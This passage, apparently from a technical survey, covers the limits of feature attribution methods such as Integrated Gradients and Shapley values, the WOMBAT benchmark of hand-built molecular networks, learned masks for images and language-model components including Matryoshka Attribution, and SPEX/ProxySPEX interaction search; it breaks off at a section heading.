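The theorem treats the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether lowering a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and decides from the attributions alone. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "raise" for any function in the class where that answer is right, and specificity is the same for "lower". Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. Always answering "raise" gives 1 and 0. Guessing thus always gives a total of 1, and for complete and linear methods no decision rule beats it:

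$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

The proof needs one function of each kind with identical attributions, such as $f$ and $g$. A rule that uses only the attributions must output "raise" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is right with probability $q$ for $g$ and $1 - q$ for $f$, so its worst-case probabilities of being right for the two kinds add up to at most $q + (1 - q) = 1$.

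Such pairs are easy to build for many features from sums of one-feature functions, $h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_d(x_d)$. With a fixed baseline $x'$, IG and Shapley values both give feature $i$ the score $h_i(x_i) - h_i(x'_i)$, which depends only on the values of $h_i$ at the input and the baseline. If $h_i = f$, replacing it with $g$ reverses the network's response to feature $i$ but leaves all $d$ scores unchanged.

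The class of functions must contain these pairs. Piecewise linear functions are sufficient, and a network with two ReLU units can compute $g$. If the user knows the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, because dividing the score by $x_i - x'_i$ gives the slope.

The theorem also requires that the function can be adjusted away from the input. This matters when SHAP uses random draws from the data, because the average output then replaces the output at 0. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, $f$ averages 0.5 and $g$ averages 0.875, so their SHAP scores at the input are 0.5 and 0.125. But a function that starts at −1 instead of 0, rises to 1.5 at 0.75 and then falls to 1 also averages 0.5. It has the same SHAP score as $f$, although its slope at the input is −2.

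Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to tasks that people use attributions for. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would, for example, turn a rejected loan application into an accepted one. Another is checking for spurious features, which the network should ignore. A function that rises from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.5$ and returns to 0 at $x = 1$ gets an IG score of 0 at $x = 1$, so a user might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the feature.

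### Why gradients are not the dividing line

IG needs gradients and Shapley values don't, yet the theorem covers both. The two example functions give the following scores, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the noise in SmoothGrad and C-LIME:

| Method | Uses gradients | Score for $f$ | Score for $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | No | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion (setting $x$ to 0) | No | 1 | 1 |
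| Derivative | Yes | 1 | −2 |
| SmoothGrad, signs kept | Yes | 1 | −1.98 |
| C-LIME | No | 1 | −1.98 |

The methods that succeed here examine the function close to the input, with or without gradients. Occlusion isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it still fails on this pair because it only compares the outputs at 0 and 1. The same is true of LIME with on/off masks.

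The derivative, in contrast, can mislead about large changes in the input. If $x$ drops all the way to 0, the output of $g$ falls by 1, as IG and the Shapley value correctly indicate, but the derivative suggests a rise.

Even for small changes, the derivative is reliable only if it doesn't vary too quickly. The function $x - 0.001\sin(3000(x-1))$ never differs from $f$ by more than 0.001, but its derivative at 1 is −2, the same as that of $g$. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this kind of example. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs at other points that the prediction alone would allow. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, even if the user knows a limit on the size of the gradient, because a tiny change to the function around the input can change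 its gradient there without changing its outputs at a given finite sample of other points. Gradients become informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

Günther and colleagues find the same division for SHAP, which is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees whose depth has a known limit. Explaining any finite number of inputs doesn't change this for the rich classes. This is a reason for caution about averaging the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discarding the features with small averages, a common practice that Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) examine in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*.

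Other negative results also apply to both families. Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove that no single attribution method can always point to a successful change and also be robust, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores. For example, suppose a model outputs $|x|$, the goal is an output of at least 1, and $x$ may move by at most 1. From $x = 0.1$ only an increase works, and from $x = -0.1$ only a decrease. A score that changes smoothly between these points must pass through 0, where it indicates no change, although a successful change exists everywhere. Fokkema and colleagues also give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, IG and SmoothGrad. One way to avoid the problem is to return several attributions instead of one.

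*Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, IG, LIME and SHAP among the methods that assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise. For example, if $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone, the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal. When the signal and noise are both 1, the input is $(2, 1)$, and IG and Shapley values with a zero baseline give $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1. The score for $x_2$ is a mistake if the scores should show which variables are related to the target, but it correctly describes the model, which does subtract $x_2$.

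### Do trained networks resemble the counterexamples?

The theorem guarantees that bad cases exist in a rich class, but it doesn't show how common they are among trained networks. Günther and colleagues' definition also counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. Someone who knows that most trained networks behave smoothly near most inputs could still learn something from a gradient. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future research.

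There is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice, such as the noisy derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues found. Günther and colleagues note that networks trained to be robust frequently have interpretable gradients, which fits their theorem. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with networks trained on eight datasets, IG and SHAP often did little better than guessing.

Another reply to the theorem is to give up its assumptions. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the theorem doesn't apply to their method, because it learns only an ordering of components and directly optimises a loss that the user chooses.

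### Querying the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the task concretely. They argue that repeatedly evaluating the model can then outperform many more complex attribution methods, and they derive bounds on the number of evaluations.

A simple bound of this kind applies to recourse. Suppose we want to know whether any permitted change to a loan application would get it approved, and at least 1% of the permitted changes would. The probability that $n$ random queries find none of these changes is at most $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many features may change, and 299 queries take less computation than IG with 300 steps. If only 0.1% of the permitted changes would succeed, 2,995 queries are needed.

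Random queries can miss a rare success, and ruling one out requires knowing more about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output changes. If the output never changes by more than 2 per unit of $x$, as with $g$, then 101 evenly spaced queries from 0 to 1 determine the output everywhere in that range to within 0.01. But a grid that fine over ten features would need $101^{10}$ queries, about $10^{20}$. Direct querying is therefore most useful for narrow questions, and someone has to choose the question, whereas a heatmap can suggest where to look.

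### WOMBAT: fourteen networks with known answers

When an attribution looks wrong, the method may be at fault, or the network may have learned something unexpected. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. These networks treat a molecule as a set of atoms that pass messages along their bonds, and each network detects one chemical motif, a particular ring-free arrangement of atoms. Matuszek and colleagues tested every network on more than five million molecules without its motif, as well as on molecules that contain it, and found no errors.

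The correct explanation is the set of atoms in all copies of the motif. The design also avoids the usual problem with baselines, because setting an atom's features to zero has exactly the same effect as removing the atom. The main metric is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-motif atom. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and an uninformative one has an AUROC of 0.5.

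Each network has two versions of its final step. In one, the output can grow without limit and depends on the atom with the strongest response. In the other, the output is always 0 or 1 for a real molecule. The average AUROC over the 14 motifs was:

| Method | Uses gradients | Unlimited output | Output of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Yes | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | Yes | 0.971 | 0.500 |
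| IG | Yes | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | No | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | No | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | Yes | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | Yes | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The saliency map and gradient times input fall to chance level when the output is 0 or 1, because of saturation. IG and Shapley values, the two methods that the theorem covers, do best in that column. They suit the benchmark because the task is to find the atoms needed for the output to rise from 0 to 1, not to measure how it responds to a small change. Querying the model directly also works for this task. If a molecule contains the motif once, removing any of the motif's atoms changes the output from 1 to 0, and removing any other atom leaves it at 1. For a molecule of 30 atoms, 31 forward passes give the exact answer. This method fails if the molecule contains two separate copies of the motif, because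 removing an atom from one copy leaves the other intact and the output stays at 1.

IG does slightly worse than Shapley values on the unlimited output. That output is a maximum over atoms, so the gradient reaches only one copy of a repeated motif. Shapley value sampling rarely ranks all the atoms perfectly when the motif is large. For the largest motif, it did so on 3 of 22 molecules, compared with all 22 for IG with outputs of 0 or 1. More samples improved its results, so part of the gap is due to limited computation. Because sampling requires so much computation, Matuszek and colleagues tested it on at most 100 molecules per motif, compared with up to 10,000 for IG.

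The poor results of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which learn what part of the molecule to keep, are partly due to the unusual networks. PGExplainer scores each bond from the final activity of its two atoms. Most atoms in these networks end with an activity of zero, so important and unimportant bonds get the same score. The networks do not explain GNNExplainer's failure on the simpler motifs, where none of 50,000 combinations of settings produced a correct explanation for any molecule.

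### How IG goes wrong on a correct network

With outputs of 0 or 1, IG ranked the atoms perfectly on every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. For one of the others, it made mistakes on 15% of the molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced such a mistake to a unit that checks whether a nitrogen atom has four carbon neighbours. Every message in the network is a product of three quantities, and at a point $\alpha$ on IG's path each of them is $\alpha$ times its true value. The unit therefore computes

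$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3),$$

which is 0 until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91 and then climbs to 1. In a real molecule it would always be a whole number.

One of the four carbons in their example lies outside the motif. Removing it has no effect on the prediction, because another part of the network handles nitrogen atoms with three carbon neighbours. Near the end of the path, however, increasing this carbon's features raises the activation of the half-active unit, which raises the output. IG includes that slope in the carbon's attribution and ranks the carbon above two atoms that belong to the motif. As with $g$, the behaviour between the endpoints differs from what one would expect from the endpoints, but here the difference changes the ranking of the atoms.

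To make the problem worse, the researchers then took the detector for a three-atom motif and added layers that pass redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. Its predictions on real molecules stayed the same. IG had ranked the atoms perfectly on all 9,999 test molecules, but with the added layers it did so on only 7.6%, although the average AUROC was still 0.97. The two networks' predictions differ only on the partly faded molecules along IG's path, which don't exist in chemistry.

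Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard, because hand-set weights can't show how common these failures are in trained networks. The ranking also changes with the network's design. They built another network from a standard type of layer to detect molecules that contain both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond. On this network, the saliency map came first (AUROC 0.788), ahead of IG (0.708) and Shapley value sampling (0.649). The saliency map ranked the atoms perfectly on only 3 of 9,999 molecules, and the other methods did so on none. This network represents oxygen internally as a row of zeros, the same as a removed atom, so IG and Shapley values with a zero baseline give the oxygen no credit, even though the network can't detect the double bond without it.

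## Learning which parts to mask: from images to language model components

Mask-learning methods search for the answer to a question fixed in advance, such as which small part of the input the output depends on most. RISE draws its masks at random, while these methods improve a mask step by step, using the derivative of the output with respect to each mask entry. They therefore need gradients, even though the finished explanation describes a finite change, which anyone can check with one forward pass. Researchers first learned masks over image pixels and later over the internal components of language models.

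### Deleting and preserving

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up the search as a game. In the deletion game, the aim is to make the class probability collapse while deleting as little of the image as possible:

$$\min_m\; \lambda\sum_u (1 - m_u) + f(x_m).$$

Here $m_u$ is the share of pixel $u$ that the mask keeps, $x_m$ is the altered image, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for deleting a pixel. The preservation game reverses this by minimising $\lambda\sum_u m_u - f(x_m)$ to find the smallest region that keeps the probability high. Fong and Vedaldi usually delete a pixel by blurring it, though they also tried a constant colour and random noise.

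If deleted pixels turn black, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $m_u$ when the mask keeps every pixel is $x_u\,\partial f/\partial x_u$, which is gradient times input. Later steps take the same kind of derivative on images the mask has already altered. Fong and Vedaldi use 300 steps, so learning a mask takes about as much computation as IG with 300 steps.

A search that follows gradients can get stuck where the output's gradient is zero. In the three-input version of the saturated network, the output under a mask is $\min(1, m_1 + m_2)$, and $m_3$ has no effect. If the deletion game starts with every mask entry at 1, small changes don't affect the output, and the penalty on deletion keeps every entry at 1. If it starts with every entry at 0 and $\lambda = 0.1$, raising $m_1$ or $m_2$ adds 1 to the output per unit and reduces the penalty by only 0.1, so both stay at 0. Raising $m_3$ reduces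 the penalty without changing the output, so $m_3$ rises to 1, and the final mask correctly deletes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and keeps $x_3$. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circular mask just large enough to suppress the score by 99%, which should avoid most such plateaus.

The preservation game has a different weakness here, because the masks $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ all keep the output at 1 with the same penalty. A learned mask therefore identifies one sufficient set of inputs, and there may be others.

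The search can also find masks that change the network's output without removing any evidence. In one photograph, the mask added sharp patterns to the sky instead of deleting the pole the network had recognised. To discourage this, Fong and Vedaldi learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalise differences between neighbouring cells, and shift the image by a few pixels at random at each step.

The resulting masks are easy to test by blurring the regions they cover. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar. Many training images for that class seem to contain spoons. In a picture of a truck, another method's heatmap highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the score from 0.717 to 0.850.

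### Fixing the area

The mask depends on $\lambda$ and on the weight of the smoothness penalty, and there is no obvious way to choose either. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove this trade-off by fixing the area $a$ of the mask and looking only for the highest output:

$$m_a = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \mathrm{area}(m) = a} f(x_m),$$

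where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of smooth masks. They repeat this for several areas and take the smallest at which the output reaches its value on the whole image. The result is an extremal perturbation: in principle, no smaller mask in $\mathcal{M}$ would be enough. In practice gradient descent may miss the best mask, so the claim is only as good as the search.

To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise their squared distance from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. For four pixels and an area of one half, the target is $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. A mask with sorted values 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 gets a penalty of $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22$. The penalty pushes the mask towards the right size and its values towards 0 or 1, which are easier to interpret than values that partly delete a pixel.

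Smoothness comes from the way they build the mask. They start from a coarse mask $\bar m$ and spread each of its values over the surrounding pixels with a kernel $k$, a bump with height 1 at its centre:

$$m_u = \max_v\, k(u - v)\,\bar m_v.$$

Ordinary blurring takes an average, which would flatten a small region of ones. The maximum keeps it at 1 and still prevents the mask from changing faster than the kernel does. (The software uses a softened maximum, because the true one passes gradients to only one position.)

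Each mask takes 1,600 steps. With the six areas that Fong and colleagues normally use, one image takes 9,600 forward and backward passes, 32 times as many as IG with 300 steps. The benefit is a series of masks that shows the order in which evidence matters. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the output never fell as the mask area grew towards the optimal size.

Fong and colleagues compared methods on PASCAL VOC and COCO, two collections of photographs with labelled objects. They used the pointing game, which measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object.

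| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |

In the pointing game, extremal perturbations score 12 to 22 percentage points higher than the gradient, but less than three points higher than RISE. Grad-CAM, which needs only one backward pass, scores higher than extremal perturbations in three of the four columns. On COCO, with another network, the 2017 masks scored 37.5%, compared with 36.4% for the gradient and 44.5% for plain occlusion. The pointing game compares a map with human labels, so it can't show which method is most faithful to the network.

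The same search works on a network's internal activity. Fong and colleagues applied it to the 528 channels (each the output of one filter) in one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. In one example, 25 channels were enough to restore the original class score.

### Swapping activations in a language model

Inside a language model, the parts to mask are mainly attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process each word's representation separately. Blurring has no natural equivalent here, so researchers take the replacement values from a second, counterfactual prompt. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". The counterfactual prompt could have Mary give the apple, making the answer "John". The output $f$ is the model's score for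 "Mary" minus its score for "John".

Activation patching tests one component by running the model on the counterfactual prompt, recording the component's activation (its output), and inserting it into a run on the original prompt. The drop in $f$ is the component's attribution. The method resembles occlusion with a more realistic baseline. Mueller and colleagues note that the component takes only values that the model produces, unlike a component set to zero. The result still depends on the choice of counterfactual. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the test finds the components that help the model favor the right name over a random name, which is a different task.

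Activation patching needs one forward pass per component. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, so with the input embedding it takes 157 passes for each pair of prompts. A gradient can approximate all of these swaps at once. If $h_i$ is the activation of component $i$ on the original prompt and $h'_i$ its activation on the counterfactual, then

$$f(h_i) - f(h'_i) \approx (h_i - h'_i)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}.$$

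Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. Interpretability researchers call it attribution patching, but as Arora and colleagues point out, it is gradient times input with the counterfactual activation as the baseline. It has the same weakness, because the slope at the original prompt may poorly predict the effect of a full swap. Averaging the gradient over several mixtures of the two prompts gives a version of IG.

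Swapping components one at a time misses redundant ones, as in the saturated network, even when the effect of each swap is measured exactly, and there are too many combinations to test them all. A learned mask changes many components together, and one backward pass still gives a derivative for each.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Earlier mask-learning methods for language models, like Fong and Vedaldi's, put a price on the size of the mask. Each price gives a mask of one size, so studying ten sizes takes at least ten training runs. Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, instead learns one score $s_i$ per component, and the ranking of the scores serves for every size. All scores start at 0, and each training step goes as follows:

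1. Pick a random budget $k$ between 1 and $n - 1$, and a random pair of prompts.
2. Find the number $c_k$ for which the values $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ add up to $k$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. These values form the mask.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, replacing each component's output with $\alpha_i$ times its own value plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value on the counterfactual prompt.
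4. Compute the derivative of $f$ with respect to each score, and adjust the scores to raise $f$.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. A budget of 1 gives $c_1 \approx -1.11$ and the mask $(0.71, 0.25, 0.04)$. A budget of 2 gives $c_2 \approx 1.11$ and the mask $(0.96, 0.75, 0.29)$. As the budget grows, every component keeps more of its own value and the order stays the same, so the masks are nested.

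The mask depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score lowers $c_k$ by 5 and leaves the mask unchanged, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. The method is therefore not complete, and the impossibility theorem does not apply to it.

### Why the first step resembles Integrated Gradients

Let $A_i$ be the derivative of $f$ with respect to $\alpha_i$. Because component $i$ outputs a mixture of $h_i$ and $h'_i$, the chain rule makes $A_i$ equal to $(h_i - h'_i)$ times the derivative of $f$ with respect to that output. This is gradient times input, computed in the partly swapped model. (In that model, $h_i$ itself may have shifted, because earlier components have changed.)

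Raising $s_i$ raises $\alpha_i$ at the rate $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$, the slope of the sigmoid. But the mask must still add up to $k$, so $c_k$ falls and lowers all the entries slightly. Together these effects give

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_i} = \alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,\bigl(A_i - \bar A\bigr),$$

where $\bar A$ is the average of all the $A_j$, weighted by $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$. Before the first step all the scores are 0, so every entry of the mask equals $t = k/n$. The factor in front is then $t(1-t)$ for every component. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the order, so the first gradient ranks the components exactly as gradient times input does at that mixture.

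A random budget makes $t$ random too. With many components, $t$ is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, and the expected gradient is

$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\bigl(A_i(t) - \bar A(t)\bigr)\,dt = \frac{1}{6}\Bigl(\mathrm{IG}^*_i - \overline{\mathrm{IG}^*}\Bigr), \qquad \mathrm{IG}^*_i = \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,A_i(t)\,dt.$$

$\mathrm{IG}^*$ is IG with a weight on each point of the path from the counterfactual ($t = 0$) to the original ($t = 1$). The weight is 1.5 at the middle of the path and 0 at both ends. On average, one step of plain gradient descent therefore gives a centred and weighted version of IG.

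In the saturated network, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, and $A_3$ is always 0. The weights are symmetric, so $\mathrm{IG}^*$ is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as ordinary IG.

Adam, the optimiser that Arora and colleagues use by default, breaks this link. It rescales each update by the size of the gradient, so with its usual settings the first step depends almost entirely on whether a component's $A_i$ is above or below average. For attention heads and MLP blocks, plain gradient descent scored almost as well as Adam.

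From the second step on, the scores differ, so a component with a low score is mostly swapped out while the gradients of the others are computed. When Arora and colleagues switched the learning off, the average score on validation data from the benchmark described below fell from 2.06 to 1.33, close to the 1.30 of 10-step IG.

### The scores and the passes they need

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because researchers had mostly tested new methods with their own metrics, which made results hard to compare. Its part on locating components covers 12 combinations of a task and a language model. The tasks include the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The test keeps the top fraction $p$ of the components, swaps all the others to their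 counterfactual activations, and measures

$$F(p) = \frac{f(p) - f(0)}{f(1) - f(0)}.$$

$F$ is 0 if the remaining components recover none of the model's preference for the right answer and 1 if they recover all of it. The main score is the area under $F$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, estimated from ten values of $p$. This score closely resembles the insertion metric for images.

Arora and colleagues tuned the competing methods and ran them again. Rounded average scores on the public test set, with attention heads, MLP blocks and the input as the components, were:

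| Method | Passes per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 0.3 |
| Gradient times input | 100–1,000 backward | 0.5 |
| IG, 5 steps | 500–5,000 backward | 0.8 |
| Activation patching | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.1 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.3 |
| IG, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 backward | 1.3 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 3,000 backward | 1.5 |
| Node Pruning | 3,000 backward | 1.6 |
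| Matryoshka Attribution | 500 backward | 2.1 |

Matryoshka Attribution has the best score and takes no more computation than the least compute-intensive run of 5-step Integrated Gradients. Differentiable binary masking and Node Pruning are earlier mask-learning methods. When Arora and colleagues trained them at many sizes and picked the best-fitting mask for each, both came within about 0.2 of Matryoshka Attribution's score, but took roughly 50 times as much computation.

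The gradient approximation of activation patching does much worse than activation patching itself. IG with 10 steps does better than both and needs far fewer passes than activation patching. So information about what happens when many components change together is more useful here than the exact effect of changing one at a time. The reverse form of activation patching, which inserts a single original activation into the counterfactual run, did no better than a random order, probably because one component can do little when all the others are processing a different prompt.

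The version of Matryoshka Attribution that scores connections between components averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, which uses a hidden test set. The runner-up at the time averaged 1.95. In an earlier competition on the same benchmark, the most effective approaches were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

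### What a score of 5.6 measures

An exact copy of the model's behaviour at every size would score 1, not 5.6. Scores can exceed 1 because some components lower the model's preference for the right answer, so swapping them out leaves a reduced model that prefers "Mary" to "John" more strongly than the full model does. Matryoshka Attribution trains on this same difference between the two names, so it learns to find the components that raise the right answer and drop those that lower it.

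Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues propose a second metric for explaining everything the model does on a task, including the parts that hurt its performance. This metric is the area between $F$ and 1, and its best value is 0. The area can't be smaller than the difference between the main score and 1, so rankings that average 5.6 on the main score must average about 4.6 or more on the second. A random order would get about 0.75, because it recovers almost nothing until it includes half of the components. A ranking can therefore get the best score on one metric and do worse than chance on the other. Training the masks to match the full model's output instead could give a low value on the second metric.

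Arora and colleagues point out another flaw in the main score. It weights circuits, the sets of components that remain after masking, by the range of sizes they cover, so four fifths of the score comes from circuits that keep at least 20% of the parts. They add a metric, compactness, that gives small circuits more weight and only checks whether the model still ranks the right answer above the wrong one. On this metric, Matryoshka Attribution's lead over IG nearly disappears for attention heads and MLP blocks, with a validation score of 0.48 against 0.47 for 10-step IG. For connections, IG was ahead, with 0.94 against 0.83. Drawing small budgets more often during training improves the compactness of Matryoshka Attribution and can put it ahead of IG, but somewhat lowers its main score.

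The evidence is therefore clearest for users who can express their goal as a loss. IG can use the same loss as its target, as it did in these tests, but it only averages derivatives along a fixed path and has no training step to improve the ranking.

Arora and colleagues also tested the method on a vision transformer with a single photograph of a dog and a cat, replacing each masked patch with its average colour. Training took 2,000 steps, or about 30 seconds, while KernelSHAP took 55 seconds for 65,536 masks. Keeping the top 2% of patches was enough for the network to rank the dog's breed first. The masks can also locate the fine-tuning changes responsible for a particular behaviour if they mix two versions of a model's weights instead of two sets of activations.

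## Removing passages from a language model's prompt: SPEX and ProxySPEX

A learned mask ranks the parts of a network but doesn't show which of them work together. In a prompt, two passages may each supply half of the evidence for an answer, or they may repeat the same fact. SPEX and ProxySPEX look for such interactions by running a language model on thousands of masked copies of the prompt. Both use only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. They predict the model's behaviour on masked prompts better than LIME or a similar linear fit. But neither paper compares its method with a gradient method, and IG needs far less computation.

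### Passages that combine or repeat each other

Let $f(S)$ be the model's output when only the passages in the set $S$ remain and placeholders replace the others. For question answering, $f$ can be the log-probability of the model's original answer, which measures how strongly the remaining passages support that answer.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns a classifier's verdict from positive to negative. Suppose that masking "fails" does the same, and that masking both makes the verdict positive again. The table compares this case with two simpler ones, using idealised outputs:

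| | Both passages needed | Either passage enough | "never" and "fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when one is removed | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Interaction score | 1 | −1 | 4 |

If both passages are needed, removing either one lowers the output by 1. These drops add up to 2, although the passages together raised the output by only 1. If either passage is enough, removing just one doesn't change the output, as in the saturated network. Shapley values correctly add up to 1 in both cases, but each passage gets 1/2 either way, so they can't distinguish evidence that must be combined from evidence that repeats.

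The interaction score for two passages is the output with both, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. It is positive when the passages have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when their effects overlap. When a model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found positive interactions between regions showing the dog and the ball, and negative interactions between different parts of the dog.

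### How SPEX finds interactions

For longer prompts, SPEX writes the output as a sum over all sets $T$ of passages:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T).$$

This is a Fourier transform for functions of on/off choices. Each term changes sign whenever a passage in $T$ is added or removed. With two passages, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the interaction score. Once the coefficients are known, Shapley values follow without any further runs of the model:

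$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

Sets with an even number of members contribute nothing to this formula, so the Shapley values in the table are the same whether the two passages combine or repeat each other.

A prompt with 128 sentences has $2^{128}$ coefficients. Even the sets of up to five sentences number about 276 million, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these involve few sentences. It then searches for them as follows:

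1. Draw eight random sets of sentences and combine them in all $2^8 = 256$ ways. Each combination makes a mask, which keeps a sentence if an odd number of the chosen sets contain it.
2. Run the model on the 256 masked prompts and take the Fourier transform of the outputs. The result is 256 totals, and each coefficient $F(T)$ contributes to exactly one of them. Because few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
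3. Identify the set $T$ behind each such total. To do this, repeat the runs with certain sentences flipped in every mask, so that kept ones disappear and removed ones return. The coefficient changes sign if $T$ contains an odd number of the flipped sentences.
4. Subtract the identified coefficients from the totals that contain them. This may leave another total with a single large coefficient, so repeat the search until no more appear.

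Flipping one sentence at a time in step 3 would take 128 repeats. SPEX instead uses 40 flipping patterns from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals. Smaller coefficients in the same total act as noise and can make some of the signs wrong. The code guarantees the right answer if the number of sentences in $T$ plus the number of wrong signs is at most five.

SPEX draws the random sets three times independently, so coefficients that share a total in one draw usually fall into different totals in another. For a prompt of 128 sentences, this takes $3 \times 256 \times 41 = 31{,}488$ forward passes, including those for the unflipped masks.

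### ProxySPEX: fewer masks, one more assumption

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number in *ProxySPEX* by using a pattern in the coefficients that SPEX finds. When a set of passages has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. They listed the sets with the largest coefficients and, for each one, calculated what share of its subsets with one member fewer were also on the list. The average share was above 80% both for film reviews and for photographs with captions. These results come from DistilBERT, a text classifier, and CLIP, which matches images to text. Neither generates text, so the pattern may be weaker in models that do.

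ProxySPEX draws masks at random, runs the language model on them, and trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict its outputs. Despite the name, these trees use no derivatives of the language model. Each tree splits the masks by whether they keep one particular passage, then splits the resulting groups again. If the average output is $v_0$ without passage $i$ and $v_1$ with it, a single split gives

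$$F(\varnothing) = \frac{v_0 + v_1}{2}, \qquad F(\{i\}) = \frac{v_0 - v_1}{2}.$$

Applying the same rule to the deeper splits converts the whole tree into Fourier coefficients without running the language model again. About 200 of these are enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

The trees work well when subsets of the features in a large interaction also have large effects, because they choose one split at a time. If both passages are needed, keeping one of them raises the average output from 0 to 0.5, so splitting on it improves the tree's fit, and the tree can then find the other. In the idealised "never fails" example, the average output is 0 whether or not "never" remains, so the first split gains nothing and the trees may miss the interaction. In a real classifier, the single words probably have some effect individually, which would help. The trees performed poorly in simulations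 where every interaction involved exactly five features.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ passages. With 128 passages, $\log_2 n$ is 7, so the cost compares as follows:

| Method | Passes for 128 passages |
|---|---|
| IG, 20 steps | 20 forward and 20 backward |
| Occlusion | 129 forward |
| ProxySPEX | 1,792 to 7,168 forward |
| SPEX | 31,488 forward |

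The 20 steps of IG take as much computation as 40 to 60 forward passes, so ProxySPEX takes at least 30 times as much computation as IG. But on the film reviews and captioned photographs, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the forward passes. It was only about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and five times as fast with CLIP, because training the trees also takes time.

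### Accuracy on new masks

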